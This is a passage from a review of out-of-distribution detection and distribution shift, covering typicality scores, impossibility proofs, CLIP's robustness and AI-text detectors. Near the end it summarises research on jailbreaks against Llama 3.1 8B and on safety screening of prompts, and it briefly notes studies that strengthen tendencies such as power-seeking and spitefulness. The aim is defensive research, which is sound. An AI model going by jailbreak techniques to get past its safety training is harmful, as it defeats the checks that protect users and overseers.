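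*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapts typicality to diffusion models, which learn the gradient of the log density. It scores an image by dividing the squared length of that gradient by the total curvature of the log density and reversing the sign. For the standard Gaussian, the score is r²/3,072, which is 1 at radius 55.4 and 0 at the origin. The paper finds that familiar images give consistent scores, though not necessarily 1, and that unfamiliar images deviate from them.

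*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that typicality has much the same faults as density. There is no obvious reason to judge an input by its distance from the origin rather than some other feature. Even a perfect model may record differences that don't matter to its user. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, but the dogs belong to 100 equally common breeds and the cats to one. A model that has learned the frequency of every breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability it gives to the cats, so ranking by likelihood would make every dog look 100 times less familiar than a cat, although half the training animals were dogs.

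## Whether a system can recognise an unfamiliar input

Raw likelihood is often a poor sign of whether an image is unfamiliar, but a detector can use any other score instead. The detector computes the score from a single input, then flags the input if the score is above a threshold and accepts it otherwise.

Statisticians call this a hypothesis test. The hypothesis is that the input came from P, and the alternative is that it came from some other process, U. In deployment, D is a mixture of the two, with a fraction α of the inputs coming from U.

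### Error rates and the area under the curve

Suppose a detector gives scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 to five photographs from P, and scores of 4, 6, 7 and 9 to four photographs of elephants. With a threshold of 5.5, it flags three of the four elephants, so its detection rate is 75%. It also flags one of the five familiar photographs, so its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%.

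The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. The area under it is the AUROC from the previous section, the share of pairs in which the unfamiliar input has the more suspicious score. Here that is 16 of 20 pairs, or 0.8.

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common elephants are, but the share of warnings that are correct does. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an elephant, a detector with the first pair of rates flags about 800 ordinary photographs for every three elephants, so fewer than one warning in 250 is correct.

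### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that every score fails against some alternatives, even if its designer knows P perfectly. For example, the wildlife station's form produces eight sentences with probability 1/8 each. Suppose the score is −log P(x), and a fault makes the form produce "the fox crossed the road" every time. The faulty process is very different from P, but all eight sentences have the same score, so any threshold flags all of them or none, and the detection rate always equals the false positive rate.

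The general proof works the same way. We can group the possible inputs by score and, within one group, move some probability from one input to another. The group's total probability stays the same, so the resulting process U differs from P but produces every score exactly as often as P does. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from both, and the AUROC is 0.5.

This requires some inputs to share a score. We could avoid that by giving each of the eight sentences its own score, from 1 to 8, but the detector still has to flag or accept each one. If it flags sentences 7 and 8, it flags a quarter of what P produces. It flags the same share of what U produces if U gives sentence 1 three quarters of the time and sentence 8 the rest of the time.

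Zhang and colleagues also give a continuous example, in which points are drawn from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian and the sign of the second coordinate is flipped whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. This leaves half the plane empty, but each point stays the same distance from the centre, so its density under P doesn't change. A plot of a hundred points would show the difference, but a test of one point's density can't detect it, and neither can the typicality test, which uses the same density.

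The theorem doesn't imply that a single U defeats every score. If we know U, the best score is the likelihood ratio U(x)/P(x), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in which P is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and U is the same curve centred on 2. Flagging low density under P means flagging values far from 0 in either direction, which has an AUROC of 0.855. The likelihood ratio flags only high values and gets 0.921. But if U is instead centred on −2, flagging low density still gets 0.855, while flagging high values gets 0.079, far worse than guessing.

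### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions under which detection can succeed. They considered a collection of possible pairs of P and U, and an algorithm that trains only on samples from P. They called detection learnable if, as the sample grows, the algorithm's error for every pair approaches the lowest that any available rule could reach.

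One necessary condition is that a single rule can come as close as we like to the lowest error on both kinds of input at once. For every α, the lowest values must satisfy

min [(1 − α) · err_P(h) + α · err_U(h)] = (1 − α) · min err_P(h) + α · min err_U(h),

where h ranges over the available rules.

The faulty form violates this. Accepting every sentence gives an error rate of α, and flagging only the fox sentence gives (1 − α)/8, so flagging has the lower error rate only if α is above 1/9. A sample from P contains no information about α, so no algorithm can make the right choice in every case. Both P and U can produce the fox sentence, and Fang and colleagues prove that such overlap generally makes detection unlearnable.

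If the supports of P and U are disjoint, a perfect rule exists, but the algorithm still has to find it. When the number of possible inputs is finite, the algorithm can reject every input that does not appear in the training sample S. This rejects everything from U, and the false positive rate is the missing mass, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Fang and colleagues show that, for a large enough fully connected network, detection is learnable for all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This helps little with photographs, because there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the missing mass stays close to 1 for any sample we could collect.

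In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that disjoint supports are not enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm can use any rule and keep drawing examples until it has enough. Suppose U always produces the same number x between 0 and 1, and P produces other numbers. A rule that accepts everything except x is perfect, but an algorithm can't tell from a finite sample of P which of the missing numbers is x. They show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all disjoint pairs. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are unfamiliar. The result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently limited set of rules includes a perfect one.

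Stronger assumptions restore a guarantee. The table separates cases where the required sample size may depend on P from those where we can fix it in advance.

| Assumption about P and U | Learnable if the sample size may depend on P | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | no | no |
| A gap of known width between the supports | yes | yes, if the support of P has a known maximum width |
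| Disjoint supports, and P or U has a density of known smoothness | yes | yes, if the support of P has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and P has a density and a convex support | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

If the width of the gap is known, the algorithm can accept every input that is within less than that distance of a training example. It never accepts anything from U, and it flags fewer familiar inputs as the examples fill the support of P. But filling a ten-dimensional cube whose sides are ten times the width of the gap would take at least four billion examples.

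A smooth density can replace the gap because it can't jump from zero to a high value. For example, if U has a smooth density, it has little probability just outside the support of P.

When the support is convex, the algorithm can accept any input inside the convex hull of the examples. This guarantee applies to very large samples. Balestriero and colleagues found almost no ordinary test images inside the hull, so the algorithm would flag nearly every photograph as unfamiliar.

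### Detectors built from a classifier

Developers usually take the score from a classifier they have already trained on familiar classes. The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, and the detector flags an input when this probability is low.

The energy score instead uses the overall size of the class scores f₁, …, f_K:

energy score = log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K).

Suppose a classifier scores one picture 10 for car and 6 for truck, and another 4 for car and 0 for truck. The softmax gives car a probability of 98.2% both times, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. The energy scores are about 10.0 and 4.0, so a detector that uses them could accept the first picture and flag the second.

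Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how much the training features vary in each direction. A difference of 10 counts as one unit in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but as ten units where it is 1.

All these scores depend on features the network learned for another purpose. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks may not represent anything that distinguishes a dog from both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that such detectors are therefore misconceived. A feature distance measures whether the network's representation is unusual, and a softmax probability measures whether the choice between known classes is close, but neither measures whether the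 input came from a different process from the training data.

In one of the paper's experiments, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it classified real trucks. In another, a network learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537.

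A detector can also mistake a familiar picture for an unfamiliar one when the picture is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them. In one comparison, detectors based on uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when distinguishing these photographs from images of new classes.

### Scale, pretraining and other remedies

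The researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images to see how much information the features contained. A real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar images. Even with them, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from new classes. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better.

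Much of the error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and on photographs of plants and animals. This is the same trade-off as in the bell-curve example.

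Larger models and broader pretraining help a system recognise unfamiliar inputs because they produce more varied features. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that two networks accepted as familiar. Each image's score was its highest softmax probability, and the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Network | New classes (ImageNet-OOD) | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77% | 66% |
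| ViT-G/14, pretrained on internet-scale data | 56% | 48% |

The larger network still missed about half the unfamiliar images. Even the linear classifier, which used the network's features and had access to the unfamiliar images, had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

Across 54 models, higher accuracy on ImageNet generally went with better detection. But some of the best detectors had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so the supposedly new classes were already in their training data.

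A flawed benchmark can also make detectors look weaker than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that another benchmark's unfamiliar set included a class the model had been trained on. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still found that a classifier with access to the unfamiliar data could detect it better than ordinary methods could, so flawed benchmarks don't explain the whole problem.

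Another remedy is outlier exposure, in which developers train the network to give every class the same probability on a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. It might therefore make a hospital's classifier less accurate on images from a new scanner.

Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

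Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights doesn't solve the problem either. That uncertainty shrinks as the training sample grows and would vanish with unlimited data from P, even though the American wildlife classifier's training data would still contain no elephants.

### The shifts that matter in practice

The best argument for these detectors is that they don't have to work against every U. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that they do reasonably well in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the network's features. Fang and colleagues' theory also supports detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They expect near cases, such as new classes of similar photographs, to be harder and possibly unlearnable.

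This defence is reasonable for a wildlife camera. The impossibility proof uses processes constructed to defeat a particular score, whereas an unexpected animal such as an elephant appears for unrelated reasons. A developer can test the detector on species that might plausibly appear and on real camera faults. But the results apply only to alternatives similar to those tested, and the defence is much weaker when somebody is searching for inputs that the detector will accept.

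### Language models

Most classifier-based detectors need a fixed set of classes, but a language model that writes summaries or translations doesn't have one. Such a model can still receive unfamiliar inputs, as when a model trained to summarise news is given a recipe, an example from *AP-OOD* (2026). To detect such inputs, *AP-OOD* computes a score from the model's representations of individual tokens. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each choice of the next token as a classification, which lets them adapt existing detectors to look for false statements in reasoning tasks.

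Others use detection to screen prompts for safety. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, collected about 40,000 ordinary prompts and converted them into lists of numbers with three text models. Their system flags a new prompt if its position relative to its neighbours is unusual, and needs no harmful examples for training. When it caught 95% of the offensive messages in a collection called OffensEval, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. (Researchers call this figure FPR@95, but they also use that name for the opposite error, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted in the table above.)

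These results probably overstate how well the system recognises harm. The safe examples are instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval consists of posts from Twitter, so a detector could do well just by recognising tweets. But on a separate test of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the system reduced wrongful refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods, which suggests it isn't merely flagging alarming words. Harmful requests can also be written in ordinary language, although Ganguly and colleagues say that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition.

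Researchers do not agree on how to prepare a model to detect unfamiliar inputs. Ganguly and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) damaged the arrangement of features that detectors rely on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites experiments with LLaMA models in which fine-tuning on familiar data improved detection.

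The best way to measure distance also varies. Ganguly and colleagues separated safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.944 using the Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 using ordinary distance. For ImageNet features, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that detection of new classes improved steadily as the researchers moved from the Mahalanobis distance to ordinary distance, by replacing the measured variation with equal variation in every direction.

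### Tracing unfamiliar text inside a model

It is hard to find text that is certainly unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small GPT-2 model one character at a time on simple stories with almost no typing errors. They then added errors to new stories and observed how the model's activations changed.

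They measured the change with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. When every word contained an error, nearly 30% more features were active than for clean text. Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of unfamiliarity into a score, which they also call an energy score although it is unrelated to the one above:

(rebuilding error) / s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

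Here s is the median reconstruction error in training, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature was active in training. A feature active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one active half the time has a weight of zero. The score is therefore high when rare features are active or the dictionary reconstructs the input poorly.

| Score | AUROC, errors in 20% of words | AUROC, errors in 80% of words |
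|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The autoencoder's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance is modest, and both scores work much better when the errors are obvious. The autoencoder is also trained on its own limited sample, so a high score may mean that the text is unfamiliar to the autoencoder even if the language model can handle it.

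The scores of clean and corrupted stories overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model whose training data probably contained many typing errors. Typing errors in only 5% of the words in a set of exam questions still lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as the researchers added more errors.

Suresh and colleagues then tried 9,938 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, on the same Llama model. About 46% succeeded. They picked the 100 features most correlated with success, and found that an average of 10.2 were active in successful attempts and 5.3 in failed ones. Part of this difference is expected, because they chose the features for that correlation.

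A detector based on the number of extra active features correctly classified 67.8% of the jailbreak attempts as successful or unsuccessful. Predicting that every attempt would fail would have been right 54% of the time. The detector missed about a third of the successful attempts and flagged about a third of those the model would have refused.

The features were more useful for changing the model. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned it so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths closer to those of failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts from the same collection, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the exam questions. The model also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything that looked suspicious.

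## How accuracy changes when the data change

A detector can only warn that an input is unfamiliar. Researchers find out whether a model still answers correctly on such inputs by collecting new data, labelling them and counting the errors. On photographs, accuracy often drops by a large but surprisingly regular amount.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers to the same public test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that this had inflated the scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They drew new candidate images from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant Flickr, and had people select from them under the original instructions. They then ran existing models on the new test sets, which had 10,000 images for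 ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model was less accurate on the new test images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and an older method lost 12.5. Chance variation between samples of 10,000 images accounts for about one point.

If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have gained little on the new images, because they came out of the most rounds of tuning. In fact they kept all of their lead and added to it. The fitted lines, in percentage points, were

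new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10),

so each point gained on the old test set was worth more than a point on the new one. Tuning could still have cost every model the same amount, which this comparison can't detect.

Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how people chose the images. Workers on a crowdsourcing site saw a grid of candidates for a class such as "goldfish" and ticked those that fitted. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it, and it averaged 0.71 for the original test images. The researchers built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidates and removed incorrect images from each.

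| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the selection rule moved the average score by 14 points, about the difference between the best and worst post-AlexNet networks tested.

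*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) also points out that matching images by selection frequency introduces bias, because nobody can measure an image's selection frequency exactly. Suppose that 80% of workers would tick a clear image and 50% an unclear one, and that ten workers see each image. If the raw Flickr candidates contain three unclear images for each clear one, 64% of the images with exactly seven ticks are unclear. If the original test set has already been filtered and contains three clear images for each unclear one, the figure is 16%. New images are therefore harder on average than original images with the same number of ticks, and the matching probably caused part of the 11.8-point drop.

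### Thousands of models on one line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues asked how widely such lines occur. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on P and on a shifted test set. They then converted both accuracies to a probit scale and compared them. This scale expresses a percentage as a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

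On this scale the points fell almost exactly on straight lines. The R² of the fit, which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training examples only moved it along the line.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model that would produce such lines. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

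Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve back to a percentage. On the probit scale, accuracy on either test set is then a straight-line function of s, so the two accuracies are straight-line functions of each other.

If a new test set lowers every probit score by 0.4, a classifier with 50% accuracy falls to 34%, one with 76% falls to 62%, and one with 95% falls only to 89%. More accurate models lose fewer percentage points although the probit shift is the same for all. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true cause.

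The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not imply such a line. It allows models with equal accuracy on P to differ widely in accuracy on D, as the census models did in Texas.

### Satellites, wildlife cameras and a new hospital

Rebuilt test sets and artificial fog are mild changes, so Miller and colleagues also used three datasets from WILDS, Koh and colleagues' collection of real shifts. One has satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and each model's score comes from the region of the world where it did worst. The models' scores on this dataset still fell close to a line, with an R² of 0.984.

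The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance was weaker on wildlife photographs from cameras absent from the training data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, with an R² of 0.881, while networks trained from scratch followed another, with an R² of 0.536.

The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not hold for tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images. The task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced it considerably.

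Later work found that this relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on old data are less accurate on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels and irrelevant features can together be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can fit a mislabelled photograph only by using some peculiarity of it. Relying on many such peculiarities may do little harm until a shift in the data changes them all at once.

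Models' accuracies in two places can also fall on a line when the models have learned nothing useful. Suppose 85% of people in one place and 90% in another belong to the larger of two classes. A model that predicts the larger class for a share c of its inputs and guesses at random with equal odds for the rest scores 0.5 + 0.35c in the first place and 0.5 + 0.40c in the second. Plotted against each other, these scores form a perfect line, although none of the models uses its input. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) found this kind of false line in real experiments, where models that always gave the same answer were among the most accurate because one class was very common. A metric that gives more weight to the rare class removed only part of the problem.

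### Subgroups hidden by the average

Suppose 95% of the cows in a dataset stand on grass, and a model recognises cows only by the grass. Its accuracy is 95% on all the cows in the dataset but zero on cows at the beach. On a dataset with equal numbers of cows on grass and at the beach, its accuracy falls to 50%, although the model hasn't changed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) cites evidence that many benchmarks contain such shortcuts, including image backgrounds, rare words and habits of medical practice.

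Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, for example from its confidence or from how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail when the subgroups in a dataset combine a class with a misleading attribute, such as cows with a grass background. When the researchers formed subgroups from the classes alone, five of the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods therefore tend to fail when average accuracy hides the largest differences between subgroups.

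### Training methods built for robustness

Many researchers have tried to prevent such failures by changing the training objective. The best-known attempt is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019. It needs training data from several known environments, such as camera sites, and favours features for which the same classifier works best in all of them. Suppose grass indicates a deer 90% of the time at one site and 60% at another, while antlers indicate a deer 85% of the time at both. Ordinary training on the pooled photographs uses both clues, but invariant risk minimisation penalises the use of grass because the best weight for it depends on the site.

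Two of the method's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then compared nine algorithms, including this one, on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They tuned all nine by the same procedure. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the best specialised methods. Much of the apparent progress had probably come from tuning new methods more carefully than ordinary training, or from choosing settings using the test data.

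Choosing the settings fairly is difficult because the developer has little or no data from D. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting shortcuts. In all but one of its datasets, each minority group had only two examples. Scores on the data used for tuning substantially overestimated the final test scores and were sometimes highest for the wrong settings. A model with an even chance of being right on each of two examples gets both right a quarter of the time. Among ten such models, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right, and the developer is likely to pick it. The study still found that some corrections helped minority groups without harming the majority.

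Training on misleading examples can make a model less accurate on ordinary ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using more and more pictures in which a usual clue points to the wrong answer. Accuracy rose on new kinds of misleading picture but fell on ordinary pictures. The models may have replaced one shortcut with another, such as avoiding the obvious answer.

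### Effective robustness

Accuracy on new data usually rises with accuracy on old data, so a raw score can't show whether a model is unusually robust. Effective robustness corrects for this. We fit a baseline β to ordinary models, so that β predicts accuracy on D from accuracy on P. The effective robustness of a new model f is

ρ(f) = acc_D(f) − β(acc_P(f)),

or its accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy we would expect.

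For years, no training method improved this number much on natural photographs. The first large gains came from OpenAI's CLIP and related models. CLIP learned to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. It classifies a picture without any training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a deer" and picking the best match.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIP with standard networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracies for two versions of the ResNet-50 architecture.

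| Test images | Standard network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Objects from odd angles and on unusual backgrounds | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Sketches | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| Art and other renditions | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| Photographs that fooled an earlier ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 22.8% |

For a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 59.85%, the line of Recht and colleagues predicts 1.11 × 59.85 − 20.2 = 46.2% on the rebuilt test set. CLIP scored 52.6%, so its effective robustness is 6.4 points. The line predicts 64.3% for the standard network, which scored 62.7%, so its effective robustness is −1.6 points. The standard network is still ten points more accurate on the rebuilt test set, so it is the better choice for someone who only needs to classify photographs of that kind.

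CLIP's gains on the last row are partly an artefact, because the test's designers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. CLIP was also less robust than the standard networks to digital alterations and deliberate attacks, by an average of 11.8%. It was especially weak when the researchers wrote the name of a wrong class on the picture.

### Five possible causes of CLIP's gains

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its composition, text used in training, text prompts used in testing, and the loss that matches images with text.

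Training set size was the easiest explanation to rule out, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the role of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, far below CLIP. Initialising the model trained with text from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

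They also ran the opposite experiment, with more varied images and hardly any text. They took a network trained only on the images from a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs and fine-tuned it on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The fine-tuned network's effective robustness was close to CLIP's.

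Over a hundred variations of the test prompts produced no real gain, and neither did training on ImageNet alone with similar loss functions. That left the composition of the training data as the main cause. Text helped indirectly, because web captions let developers use varied images that nobody had sorted into classes. The experiments don't show which property of the varied data matters. Models could learn more general features from these images, or the images could simply include the test conditions.

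### Training without sketches or paintings

CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many drawings, so a sketch is much less novel to it than to a network trained on ImageNet. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first tested whether CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on training images that closely resemble the test sketches. They added the ImageNet training images to LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Then they removed every LAION image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did, which took out 8.3 million of about 200 million images.

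A CLIP model trained without close copies of the test sketches had 44.8% accuracy on them, down from 50.2% with the copies included. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%. Close copies therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage. But the remaining data still contained millions of other drawings, so a model trained without sketches of dogs could still have learned what drawings look like from sketches of cats.

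In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole category of renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, from a set of LAION images. They labelled 19,000 images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. They set the thresholds strictly enough that about 98% of the images in each group belonged there. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind.

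They trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images each time and varied only the mix.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural test images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The ratio between the accuracy of the model trained only on natural images and that of a model trained on random LAION images stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

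For sketches and paintings, the "new" domain was largely in CLIP's training data already. Such renditions make up at least 7.9% of the LAION images, so they are well inside the support of P. For such a model, a test set of sketches only changes how often familiar kinds of image appear, much as a night camera does when P already contains some night photographs. At least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, about 5,000 pictures, are also renditions, although ImageNet was supposed to have none.

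There was still some real transfer, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, although a few misfiled drawings may have helped. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. On shifts between kinds of photograph, such as unusual angles, the natural-only model kept all of CLIP's effective robustness, so that advantage can't come from drawings. It may come from web photographs taken at odd angles, which nobody has removed the way drawings were removed.

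Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on most leading models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that developers often disclose little about their training data. They add that these models are trained in several stages, each with its own distribution. A coding question in an odd format may resemble text from the first stage but none of the later examples of instructions and answers.

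Adapting a pretrained model can also reduce its robustness. Fang and colleagues cite research in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. In *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift*, Dong, Zhao and Lu (2026) argue that using a model unchanged, fine-tuning it and training a new one can each be best, depending on the shift. They use labelled data from D to fit a simple model that combines all three. The combined model is at least as good as any of the three on that data, but it may not be on later data.

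### Detectors of AI-written text

Software that tries to recognise text written by language models has the same problem. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, separately on each of four collections of human and machine text. On the kind of text it was trained on, the resulting detector matched or beat most of the specialised detectors they compared it with. They then tested each version on the other collections. The table shows the share of machine-written text it caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human text.

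| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE (ten kinds of text) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five kinds of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

A detector that flagged texts at random would catch 1%, so the lowest figures are barely better than guessing. The MIRAGE detector transfers well to peer reviews, but the peer-review detector transfers badly to MIRAGE, perhaps because peer reviews are so alike.

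Shen and colleagues also ran a milder test, in which they trained the detector on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested it on the tenth. The detector gave 99.4% of the new texts a probability of machine authorship below 5% or above 95%, but only 69% of these confident answers were right. It wrongly gave 60.4% of the human-written texts a probability of at least 95%.

The average AUROC in this test was 0.934, but AUROC measures only how often machine text scores higher than human text. If human texts score 0.97 and machine texts 0.999, the AUROC is perfect, yet a threshold of 0.95 flags all the human texts as machine-written. Raising the threshold would help, but choosing the new threshold requires human-written examples of the new kind of text. Even with a threshold that flagged only 1% of those examples, the detector caught just 58.8% of machine text on average.

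Pooling several collections for training helped but left a large gap. Adapting a second detector to the new source with ten labelled examples each of human and machine text, then combining it with the first, raised the score from 58.8% to 69.0%. This helps a school that can collect such examples, but it doesn't make the detector safe for disciplinary decisions.

### Trained tendencies in new settings

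Developers also train language models to have general tendencies, such as cooperation or honesty, from a limited set of examples. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how strengthening one tendency changes others. They tested 24 tendencies in three models, including spitefulness, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. To strengthen a tendency, they used four methods: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the tendency. Another language model then scored the results on all 24 tendencies.

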